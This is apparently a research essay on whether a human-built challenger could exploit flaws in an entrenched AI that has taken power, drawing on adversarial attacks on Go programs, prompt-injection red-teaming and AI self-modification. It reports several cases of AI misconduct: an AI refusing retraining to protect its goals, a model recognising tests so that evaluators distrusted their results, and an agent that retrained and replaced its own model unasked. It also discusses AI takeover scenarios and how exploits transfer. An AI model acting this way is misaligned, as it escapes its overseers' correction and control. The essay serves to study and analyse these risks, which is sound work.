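Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model had said it was being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

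## Can an exploit be found on a copy or a relative of the target?

Detectors like Blacklight can flag only the queries that reach them, so they can't detect an attacker practising on a copy of the target, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. This is probably the best reply to the objection that an entrenched AI would restrict probing. A challenger could search for an exploit elsewhere and approach the live target only when ready to use the exploit.

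The attacker can also reset a copy after every attempt, so it never learns from a loss, and can check a suspected weakness without risking anything. But a copy of a model that recognises tests will recognise them too. It might hide a weakness or fake one during practice, so a win against it would be weaker evidence than a win against a copy of KataGo.

An attacker without an exact copy of the target might have a relative of it, such as an older version or a different system trained similarly. Most of the direct evidence on whether exploits transfer from a relative to the target comes from Go.

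### From KataGo to other Go programs

Wang and colleagues ran their adversary, which trained only on KataGo, against two other programs without further training. They set both programs to play at a superhuman level. Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits per move, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000 rollouts, a similar measure of search. At these settings, each program won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits, which the team considers superhuman.

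The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), by capturing rings of stones as it did against KataGo. With so few games, the true win rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo, so the difference may be due to chance.

These rates are far below the adversary's 97% against KataGo, but they are remarkable for a program that loses to novices. One of the researchers noted in an online discussion that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250.

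Tseng and colleagues built a transformer program that was a more distant relative of the target. The same adversary, again without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Two programs can therefore acquire the same flaw without sharing a network design or any training games. The transformer is not superhuman with so little search, so this result does not show transfer to a superhuman target.

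An attacker who could keep playing Leela Zero would win about once every 16 games, but a single attempt would fail 94% of the time.

An adversary that transfers poorly to a new target can still give further training a head start. Training the adversary further until it won most of its games against the transformer took less than a fifth as much computing as the adversary's original training. But this required access to the transformer, so the head start helps only an attacker who also has a copy of the new target.

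### Why a person did better than the program

Kellin Pelrine learned the ring strategy from records of the adversary's games and then tried it on KGS, a public Go server. He played JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that had no connection with the team and was the strongest program available on the server. He won 14 of 15 games without access to its network.

He also gave the program a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

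Other people have since used the strategy to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, and Tseng and colleagues report that Golaxy is also vulnerable. FineArt and Golaxy are closed, so outsiders cannot download them to train an adversary against them. Wang and colleagues had warned that an attacker could learn an exploit on an open system and use it on a closed one, which has since happened in Go.

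| Attacker | Target | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | KataGo, 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Adversary | Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | 6.1% of 132 |
| Adversary | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 rollouts | 3.5% of 142 |
| Adversary | Vision transformer, 512 visits | 2.5% |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005, on a public server | 14 of 15 |

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation for the gap between the adversary and human players. He had tried positions with rings on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo does. But the programs choose differently among moves that look almost equally good. The adversary is objectively losing while it sets up its trap, and many ordinary moves would spoil its plan. A different program may play one of these moves by accident.

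The adversary had no reason to guard against moves that KataGo would not play. Wu thinks it memorised sequences that suit KataGo's habits rather than looking for a set-up that leaves any opponent few ways out. Even after trapping the ring, it often blunders and gives its opponent a chance to escape, sometimes several times in one game. KataGo rarely takes these chances, so the adversary did not learn in training that the moves allowing them were mistakes.

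A small difference in how two programs play can have a large effect over a long plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan passes through 20 moments at which a particular reply from the target would spoil it. If KataGo avoids that reply 99.8% of the time, the plan works in 96% of games. If another program with exactly the same blind spot avoids it 87% of the time, the plan works in only 6%.

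According to Wu, human players with a winning position usually close off every escape, including those the program shows no sign of seeing, which the adversary does not do. Most of them beat KataGo less reliably than the adversary does, because they have had less practice against KataGo's habits. But what they learn as they improve seems to carry over better to other programs.

Wu's account is based on watching games as an experienced player, and the experiments do not rule out another cause. During its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often planned for moves its opponent did not play. The team did not give it a correct model of the new opponents, which would have taken a lot of programming, and was unsure whether doing so would have helped. Under both explanations, the failures came from knowledge that was too specific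 to KataGo.

Pelrine's 14 wins were against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo, so they are also not directly comparable with the adversary's results. There are reports of people beating the more distantly related programs, but no win rates.

### Exploits that people can understand

Nobody can memorise every sequence that beats a Go program, so a human player has to learn the exploit as a general idea. The player can then adjust when the opponent makes an unexpected move, where a memorised sequence would give no guidance.

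This difference could be decisive for a challenger that practised on a relative and had only one attempt at the real target. Such a challenger would have good reason to find out why an exploit works, even after the exploit wins every practice game.

This does not always hold. The faint noise that fools one image classifier often fools others, although it means nothing to a person. It may transfer because the attack takes a single step, so the target has no chance to deviate from what the attacker planned for. The ring strategy is also unusually easy to describe, and an exploit of a more complex system might have no summary that a person could follow.

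The programs that lost to transferred exploits were also frozen. If JBXKata005 had learned from its first loss, Pelrine might have won far fewer than 14 games.

### Attacks on language models

Language models provide some evidence from outside Go. One common attack on them is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it follows them instead of its user's. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks on its own systems.

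In an early training run, the attacker practised against nine frozen models. The researchers then tried the attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each model.

The set-up encouraged this, because the attacker could query a model before submitting its final attack and so had little reason to look for one that would work on all of them. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker had often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so the researchers added varied defenders to make it search for each one's particular weaknesses. The result is therefore little guide to how well an attacker could do against a model it could not query. Wallace and colleagues also found that one general style of attack worked reliably against a wide range of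 models. As in Go, the general idea seems to have transferred better than specific attacks based on it.

GPT-Red also practiced on a stand-in instead of the live target. The target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation on which to test its attacks. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. In this one case, the simulation was close enough even though GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the agent's underlying model and software.

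### Flaws in public code

Ordinary software is easier to study on a copy because every installation of a given version contains the same code. The programming language PHP, for example, runs on more than 70% of websites by some estimates. In August 2026, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with help from an OpenAI model, and Google's Wiz team independently found that flaw and a related one weeks later. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

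*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif audited PHP's source code, which anyone can download, using only generally available models and no special tools. The published accounts mention no probing of live websites, so the public code was apparently enough to find the flaws. But the auditors also had earlier work to draw on. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and it credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability. One flaw's history went back to an outside audit in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

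PHP's developers did not act on that flaw in 2024. Every possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. After Calif's report on 11 August, the fix became their top priority, but it still took ten weeks. They released emergency patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned because details had leaked.

Some attackers were faster, making the first attempts on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Two days after the patches, dozens of experts said that no attempt had worked and that most of the available demonstration attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there was still no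 sign of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

A more serious attack shows that someone who has found a flaw in shared code may still have much work to do to fit the attack to a target's set-up. The security firm Dream reported that an attacker had written a version of the attack for one firewall, with separate settings for different versions of its software. Greig explained in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) that the attacker still needed another flaw to take full control.

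Many of the targets will also stay frozen. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the patch. Another estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched.

Publishing a patch can even help attackers for a while. The software company Chainguard published the fix hours before the official release, and anyone who compared it with the old code could start working out what it repaired. An AI that patched itself in private would not give its opponents this hint.

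### What weakens transfer

The older the attacker's copy, the more the target may have changed since. Even without a deliberate repair, ordinary training can change which exploits work best. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the strongest KataGo network and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained on, even though one network was much stronger than the other.

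When an AI is deliberately hardened, exploits transfer more easily from new versions to old ones than the reverse. In the nine rounds of attack and defence that Tseng and colleagues ran, new adversaries usually beat old defenders, but old adversaries rarely beat new defenders. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other GPT models, the attacks similarly succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. A challenger with an old copy would need its exploit to transfer from the old version to the new one, which is harder.

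A simple model illustrates how quickly an old copy could lose its value. If the target changes once a week and each change has a 5% chance of removing a given flaw, the flaw survives a year with probability 0.95^52, or about 7%. With ten such flaws, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − 0.95^52)^10, or about 51%. This assumes that the flaws disappear independently, which may overstate the attacker's chances because one repair could remove several related flaws. The attacker also would not know which flaw had survived, and testing them one by one would again require repeated trials against the live target.

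The target, or its developer, can also search the target's past versions for exploits before anyone else does. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack models up to GPT-5.5, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one class of direct attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In a separate exercise modelled on a public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded.

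The protection extended only partly to unfamiliar situations. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks in tests using attacks and kinds of task that the researchers had kept out of training. Its protection still generalised better than KataGo's did from one kind of ring to another.

An AI that kept copies of its earlier versions could run the same search as a challenger, and could test the results on its current version. With more computing power than the challenger, it would probably find most of the flaws first. But the challenger needs only one flaw that still works, so the AI would have to find and repair every flaw the challenger might use. It might also choose not to repair a flaw if doing so made it worse at something it needed. PHP's developers left a known flaw unrepaired for two years because they feared what the repair would break.

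## Does a narrow set of moves help the attacker or the defender?

KataGo and its adversary could each only place a stone or pass. Calling Go "narrow" in this way can mean four different things, and they don't all favour the same side. It can mean that there are few legal moves, that both players know the rules and neither can change them, that anyone can simulate the game exactly with little compute, or that the victim has to play and can't retaliate outside the game.

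### Whom each condition favours

A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, counting the 361 points on the board and a pass. This small set of moves gives the attacker fewer ways to set a trap, but it also gives the defender fewer ways to escape one.

Fixed and known rules mostly help the defender, because any sequence of moves that can beat KataGo is one it could in principle have encountered in self-play. They also help the attacker a little, since nobody can change the rules to stop an exploit from working.

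An exact simulator helps anyone who needs to practise, whether attacker or defender. To practise against a target, an attacker has to know how the target acts and what happens as a result. A copy of the target shows only how it acts. In Go, a short program can simulate the results, because it can work out exactly which stones come off the board. No such program exists for the consequences of a cyberattack or a strike on a power station. KataGo's developers also used the simulator, for many more games than the attackers did. But losing it would probably hurt a weak attacker more, because a long trap depends on precise predictions, while a stronger opponent can often win with generally sensible play.

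A victim that cannot refuse, change the rules or retaliate helps only the attacker.

### Would a wider world contain more flaws?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they thought a robust AI should be easy to build for it. Go programs play far better than people on average, and the attacker has only a limited set of valid moves each turn. Go is also zero-sum, so in theory playing well doesn't conflict with being hard to exploit. Since all three of their defences failed even in Go, they expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings. Gleave made the same argument to Scientific American, saying that if the problem can't be solved in Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing similar problems in chatbots.

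If they are right, an AI acting in the wider world should have more flaws than KataGo. Extra flaws help against a target that keeps repairing itself, but they don't help an attacker who can make only a few attempts, unless flaws also become more common among the plans it tries. Suppose one plan in a million beats the target. If a wider world offers ten times as many plans, and ten times as many of them work, a blind search still takes a million trials on average, but the defender has ten times as many flaws to repair.

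### Exploits among simulated robots

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked could move their joints continuously, so they had far more possible moves than a Go player. The other three conditions still held: the physics was fixed, the simulator was exact, and the frozen victims had to play.

Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores, even though the adversary saw only the victim's actions and could not query its network. The attack on KataGo took far more compute, but KataGo was also much more skilled than these victims, so the difference in compute is weak evidence about the effect of having more moves.

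Besides the game in which a runner has to get past a blocker, the experiments included a penalty shoot-out and two kinds of sumo wrestling. In the shoot-out, as in the blocking game, the adversary won without ever standing up. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

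The adversary did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because 15 numbers describe a four-legged opponent's position and 24 describe a humanoid's, so the attacker has less to manipulate. The result fits the view that narrowness protects the defender, but the comparison involves only two body types, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to trick into falling over.

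To win, the adversary had to find the particular strange positions that made its victim play badly, which took a lot of practice. Opponents that just moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in sumo and the blocking game.

The runner that could not see its opponent almost always beat the adversary, but it did worse against ordinary blockers, which won 78% of games against it, compared with 47% against the runner that could see. An ideal reasoner would never do worse for having more information, so the flaw lay in how the runner used what it saw. The runner could have escaped the exploit by ignoring its opponent, if it had known when to do so. KataGo could not do the same, because playing Go requires seeing the other player's stones.

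Retraining helped the runner only for a while. After the runner practised against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary, which won at least as often as the first one had. The first had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new one lay on the ground and tripped it. The retraining seems to have cured the runner's confusion, but an adversary could still win through physical contact.

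### What the defender gains from a wider world

Tseng and colleagues' argument depends on the attacker keeping its query access and practice games when the setting becomes wider. An attacker in the real world could lose both, and the defender would have many more replies, such as leaving, stalling, calling for help, changing its routines or attacking first. Even within poker, Libratus could answer an unusual bet by calculating a new strategy for it.

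Contests in the wider world also need not be zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues avoided non-zero-sum games such as driving because even the best strategy may be exploitable. A driver who sensibly brakes to avoid a crash can lose the right of way to one who never brakes. The reckless driver gains by being willing to risk a collision, even if the other driver's reasoning has no flaw. This kind of pressure can help either a weak challenger or an entrenched AI, depending on which has more to lose.

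### Taking away the other side's options

A Go player can't stop the opponent from making a legal move, but in an open conflict one side may be able to cut the other's communications or shut down its computers. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied this kind of interference in small poker and grid games. The attacker controls the environment instead of playing, and before the victim acts, it can delete one of the victim's legal actions without telling the victim. The victim trains for 500 games, then the attacker adjusts which actions it deletes, and the cycle repeats 20 to 25 times.

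Deleting the victim's best action a* at decision point h, so that it has to take action f instead, costs it about

ρ(h) · [Q(h, a*) − Q(h, f)]

where ρ(h) is how often play reaches that point and Q is the result the victim can expect after an action. The simplest game in the study shows how this works. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards, a jack, queen or king, and the higher card wins. A player who holds the king and faces a one-chip bet wins two chips by calling and loses one by folding, so forbidding the call costs three chips each time. The trained attacker forbade exactly that. When the victim held the jack, it forbade folding, so the victim had to pay to see a hand it was certain to lose.

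Having many options gives a player little protection if an opponent can remove the important ones. In the largest poker game, with 5,531 situations for the victim to learn, the victim lost 0.09 chips per hand when it kept all its options, 0.63 when the attacker deleted actions at random, and 3.00 when the attacker had learned which to delete. In a game where the victim had to reach a goal on a grid without being caught, always forbidding it to move up made no difference, because it took another route. An attacker that chose what to forbid at each position lowered the victim's average score from +0.70 to −0.58.

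More training did not help the victim. In a mid-sized poker game, a victim showed no sign of recovery after practising for another 15,000 hands once the attacker had stopped changing its choices. In a smaller game, players that had trained without certain options lost about 2.7 chips per hand, while a player that had trained normally and lost those options only during the test lost 0.58. One likely reason is that their opponents were training too, and a player with forced moves is easy to predict. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since in the simplest game the victim lost nearly as much to a frozen opponent as to a learning one.

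The victims may have shown "no recovery" because they had learned to play about as well as their remaining options allowed. Kujur does not calculate how well a perfect player could have done with those options.

Removing options, unlike using an exploit, also does not depend on a flaw in one particular opponent. In the simplest game, deletions learned against one victim did as much damage to new victims as deletions learned separately for each. The experiments covered only games with at most five actions per turn, and the attacker could usually see the victim's private cards. When the attacker could see only public information, it did less damage, but still clearly more than random deletion. If the same holds in larger conflicts, removing options favours whichever side controls the infrastructure that both depend on, which is more likely to be an AI that already holds power.

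### Was the pass exploit a real weakness?

Whether an exploit works sometimes depends on how the game is defined. The first adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early, in positions that a human player would have counted as wins for KataGo. At the end of a game of Go, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee. Under the team's computer rules, a program scored the board as it stood. *Adversarial policies in Go* acknowledges that KataGo's assessment that it was winning was "in a way" right.

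In the forum discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several Go players dismissed the result as a technicality. One argued that KataGo had trained under different rules that would have given it the territory despite the dead stones. Tony Wang replied that the adversary had played under rules KataGo had trained on, and called the result a genuine exploit of its network. The critic then checked the definitions and withdrew the claim.

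The training rules ignore dead stones in a territory only if the group around it is so safe that the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. In the example games, KataGo's groups did not meet this standard. Another participant thought the positions looked enough like safe ones to mislead the network, and that its training had probably included too few of these positions for it to learn the difference. This participant saw no reason to fix the problem, since a little search already did and extra training might make KataGo weaker elsewhere.

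KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. The network received the rules as input and still misjudged the position, so the weakness was real. But the same moves would lose in a game between two people at a Go club. The ring exploit doesn't depend on the scoring rules, because KataGo loses the stones under any common rules.

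The attackers also chose the rules, from several sets that KataGo supports, and a program enforced the result. A challenger that outmanoeuvred an entrenched AI in a vote or a court case would still need the AI to accept the outcome, or someone who could force it to.

### Attackers who ignore the rules

Research on image classifiers has had a similar problem with definitions. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the rules shared by more than fifty papers on defending classifiers. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small fixed limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally, for instance, can crop the picture as obviously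 as they like to get past a copyright filter, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.

A common example in this research was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

They also tested a defence for a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the usual rules, which restricted the attacks allowed. When they let the attacker change the background freely while leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle typically took only about six queries to produce an error.

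Rules like these can also make an attacker look too strong. Gilmer and colleagues note that defence papers often give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and its training data, although a real website might ban someone after the first forbidden upload. They add that most papers make the defender commit to a method first, whereas if the attacker had to commit first, the defender could collect examples of the attack and train on them.

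The attack on KataGo had the same mixture of restrictions and privileges. The adversary could not do anything like knocking over the sign, such as cutting the power to KataGo's computer, but KataGo had to commit first and could not ban its opponent.

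## Would an entrenched AI stay fixed?

KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the adversary trained, so the adversary could adapt to KataGo but KataGo could not adapt in return. The objection to treating the Go results as evidence assumes that an entrenched AI would keep changing. Whether it would depends on whether one means its goals, its weights or its tactics, since each can change separately.

### Goals, weights and tactics

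An AI's goals are what it tries to bring about. Its weights determine how it judges a situation. Its tactics and memory are everything else that affects what it does next, such as its instructions, records of past events and the programs around the network.

An AI can stop being vulnerable to an exploit even if its goals and weights don't change. After the patch against the pass exploit, KataGo still played to win and its network still misjudged the same positions, but KataGo could no longer pass in them.

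Language models can make this kind of change without a programmer. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested AI agents with frozen weights that handled requests from simulated bank customers. All the agents could look up the bank's policies. Some also had a searchable memory, where they wrote a short rule after each conversation about what had worked or failed. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times. Agents with memory that were told only whether they had succeeded did so 1.6 times as often as the same model without memory. Those that were told the correct actions after each failure succeeded 2.6 times as often. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, but they have released their data.

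The agent kept failing many tasks even with memory. Without memory, it never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With memory and corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once but failed the other 62 on all four attempts, even though it had received the right answer after failing. The agent that learned only from success and failure sometimes failed a task it had just solved, repeating its success on the next attempt 88% of the time.

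### How the AI systems of 2026 change after release

Most of today's AI agents have frozen weights, as KataGo did. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of constant retraining. It also points out that a frozen model can adapt only through its input, which includes its instructions and anything it retrieves from memory.

Developers also present frozen weights as an advantage because they keep a model's behaviour consistent, though attackers benefit from this consistency too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told developers in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date were identical everywhere and "do not change".

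An AI's behaviour can still change between model versions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that it updates from time to time. One edit can therefore change how the model behaves in many conversations at once. A model can also use whatever is in its context, the text it is processing. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words), enough for a long record of earlier mistakes.

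New versions also come out quickly. By October, Anthropic's *Release notes* already mentioned Claude Opus 5.5. An attacker who took six months to develop an exploit for one version could easily find that people had moved on to another.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe a wider shift in research from updating weights towards memory, reusable skills and rules for how agents interact. They also cover methods that adjust a model's weights while it is in use. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports a recent experiment that went further by letting a model edit itself. Jiajun Fan and others gave a model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers to maths problems. The model found an internal signal that separated its finished answers from those that had run out of space, and weakened that signal in its weights. Its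 accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, adds that the researchers also gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and that larger models repaired themselves better.

The graded answers showed which problems the model had got wrong. An AI that loses to an unfamiliar trick might have no information except that it lost, and would still have to identify which of its decisions was the mistake.

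### Why an entrenched AI would probably adapt

An AI that could take power and hold it against human opposition should be able to correct its own weaknesses faster than developers now correct their models' weaknesses. It could record a loss, warn its other copies, change its tactics within minutes and retrain later. KataGo's repairs came only after people had noticed the problem and written training positions.

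AI agents can already share lessons easily. In the system that Tablan and colleagues used, a lesson from one agent becomes available to every agent connected to the same memory. Lessons from one model can also help a different model. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it was given lessons written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points when it was given Mistral's. An entrenched AI that replaced its own model could pass a similar record to its successor.

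All this helps only if the AI survives the loss and notices it. It can learn from losing one server to an exploit, but not from losing control of everything. An attacker could also use a shared memory to mislead every copy at once. The system in the experiment filters out malicious entries, but an attacker might stage a failure that leads the AI to draw the wrong lesson in good faith.

### Why it might refuse to retrain

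An AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason not to change its weights. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI building a more capable successor faces the same problem its human builders did, because the new system may not share its goals. The AI runs the same risk if it retrains itself, since retraining could change its goals.

Reusing the original training objective would not remove the risk. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips. Training rewards it for bending metal into the right shape, so it comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, yet the first AI would regard it as a failure. To avoid this, the first AI would have to find its real goals among billions of weights. The difficulty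 of interpreting networks is also one of the main obstacles to aligning AI with people.

Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can prevent it, and therefore to pause self-improvement until they have solved alignment. Meanwhile, they could run on faster hardware or make exact copies of themselves. Copying would still be risky for an AI that wants *itself* to bend the most metal, because its copies would compete with it.

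Research on current models gives this worry some support. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one new task after another can weaken its general abilities, its willingness to follow instructions and its safety training. But they cite another study in which some of the apparent loss was recoverable, and freezing the network's lower layers largely prevented this recoverable loss.

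Testing the retrained version would help, but an entrenched AI would have to repeat the tests for each new version of itself. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification rather than the computing time, since every earlier test and safety review applied to the old weights. A new version with different goals might also recognise the tests and behave well until the old version had handed over control.

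Even a small risk from retraining adds up over many rounds. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of changing the AI's goals in a way it would consider disastrous. If it retrains every week, its chance of getting through a year without such a change is 0.99^52, or about 59%. It would do better to rely on memory for most problems and retrain only when a flaw was a greater threat than retraining.

There are good reasons to doubt that an entrenched AI would be this cautious. Many people who fear misaligned AI are still building more capable systems, so seeing the danger is evidently not enough to stop someone. Competition makes restraint harder, because if 99 AIs refuse to improve themselves and one goes ahead, that one has the best chance of ending up in power. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at agreeing not to race. But current agents do not reliably show such caution. Irregular's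 September 2026 report, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, describes experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model behind future instances of itself without being asked.

The argument also stops applying once an AI knows how to align its successors. An AI that could defeat human opposition might well have solved that problem already, or might solve it soon after with the resources it had gained.

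### Goals that last a billion years

Goals could stay fixed for much longer than any network in use today. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a set of goals for millions or even trillions of years. Part of their case is that computers can correct errors in stored data. In a discussion of the work in late 2022, Finnveden gave an example, using a published failure rate for computer memory:

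1. With no protection, a single bit has about a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years unchanged.
2. If the computer stores each bit five times and resets all five to the majority value every day, a whole petabyte (a million gigabytes) survives intact with a probability of about 99.99%.
3. Keeping five such stores in different places, and replacing any that fail within a day, protects against accidents such as earthquakes. The data then takes up 25 times as much space.

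A commenter named Trammell asked whether this much redundancy would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against its rivals. Finnveden replied that it would use few resources if only a handful of crucial files needed it, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

Whether an AI with such stable goals could also keep learning depends on how its goals are stored. If they are in a separate file, the AI can retrain everything else and keep the file. Finnveden mostly had in mind an AI whose goals are spread across many habits of thought, as they seem to be in people, so that new experiences might shift them. Restarting the AI from a stored copy could undo such a shift, but it would also erase what the AI had learned since the copy was made. The AI would then fall for the same tricks again unless it had kept the lessons somewhere else. If reading those lessons could change its goals, it would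 have to restrict what it remembered.

Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that stable goals do not prevent bad reasoning. Dai imagined a civilisation that has permanently committed itself to maximising pleasure. One of its AIs comes across an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in this civilisation, and the design actually produces something else, so the civilisation stops serving its goal without ever changing it.

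Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested repeating the reasoning under different conditions and having many people and AIs review it. A civilisation could also confine most of its AIs to narrow jobs and let none of them do anything like philosophy, though Finnveden thought this was a bad idea. An AI that ignored unfamiliar arguments would be harder to mislead in this way, but also slower to recognise a real warning.

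### Copies with the same flaws

Review by many AIs works much less well if they are copies of one another. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents running the same model bet on the answers to two-choice questions. The agents tended to be wrong about the same questions, with an average correlation ρ of 0.70 between their errors. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

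N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

which is about 1.4 for ten agents. However large N becomes, the result stays below 1/ρ, or 1.43. Markets with up to 40 agents did no better. Begin and colleagues used small open models and questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figure may not apply to more capable systems. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research across many pairs of models in which errors became *more* correlated as the models became more capable.

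The same work argues that a model unlikely to produce a certain kind of security flaw is also unlikely to look for it or notice it. An entrenched AI that attacked itself to find its weaknesses could therefore miss some that a differently built challenger would find.

Models can have this problem without being exact copies. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different altered images it took to fool at least 85% of 20 handwritten-digit classifiers. After all 20 had trained on labels from the same teacher model, it took fewer images, although each classifier on its own was about as hard to fool as before.

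Copies that share their memories can close a flaw soon after the first of them reports a loss, so an attacker would do best to use an exploit on many copies at once, before any warning spreads. The AI could protect itself by running several different models, but models with different weights might also have different goals. Giving copies of one model different roles could add some variety without that risk. When Begin and colleagues did this, using roles such as sceptic and subject expert, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44.

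### Which exploits would last

If an AI's tactics stay the same for a while, it will have predictable habits. For example, it might always respond to a certain kind of alarm by moving guards from the same place. An opponent can find such a habit by watching, without access to the network. But the AI can drop the habit as soon as it notices someone exploiting it, so the exploit works once and perhaps a few more times.

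A misjudgement in the weights is harder to correct. A warning in memory helps only if the network recognises the situation it describes, and the network is the part that misjudges that situation. If a Go-playing language model kept a note that closed rings of stones can be captured, it would still have to recognise that a ring was forming and judge whether the ring was in danger. More search, or a separate program that counted liberties, might make up for some of the weakness. If the AI refused to retrain, the misjudgement would remain in every copy, and even retraining might fix only the variations it had already seen, as happened with KataGo. In this respect, an entrenched AI would most resemble the victims in the game experiments.

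Learning can correct an AI's mistakes, but it does not remove a constraint that follows from the AI's goals. Suppose an AI's goals require it to protect a particular archive. An opponent who can threaten the archive can make the AI spend resources guarding it, or give up something it values less, even if the AI foresees the threat and reasons perfectly. The AI could make copies, but it could not stop caring about the archive without giving up the goal. A refusal to retrain would be a similar constraint, since an opponent could rely on it when planning.

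To use such a constraint, an opponent has to know what the AI wants, which the AI has reason to hide. Even then, the opponent is more likely to win a concession than to bring the AI down. An AI will give up something minor to save the archive, but it is unlikely to surrender power, because that would endanger the archive and everything else it wants.

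## Which conditions would a human-built challenger have?

Whether a challenger could find and exploit a flaw in the AI depends on how far the AI's takeover has gone. Early on, the AI may have copied itself to computers around the world while people still hold the weights it started from. It may later retrain itself, so that people no longer have a copy of the version that is running. If it then gains control of most computing power and communications, people could build a challenger only in secret and at small scale.

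The attackers of KataGo had all four of the conditions in the table. A challenger would have less of each as the takeover advanced.

| Situation | Fixed target | Query access | Repeated trials | Known rules and a usable simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has spread, but people hold its original weights | Mostly. A stored copy stays fixed, but live copies can gather memories and new tools. | Full. People can run the copy on any input and read its weights. | Unlimited on the copy. Several live attempts too, because people keep their computers if one fails. | Partial. People can build test networks but can't reproduce the internet. |
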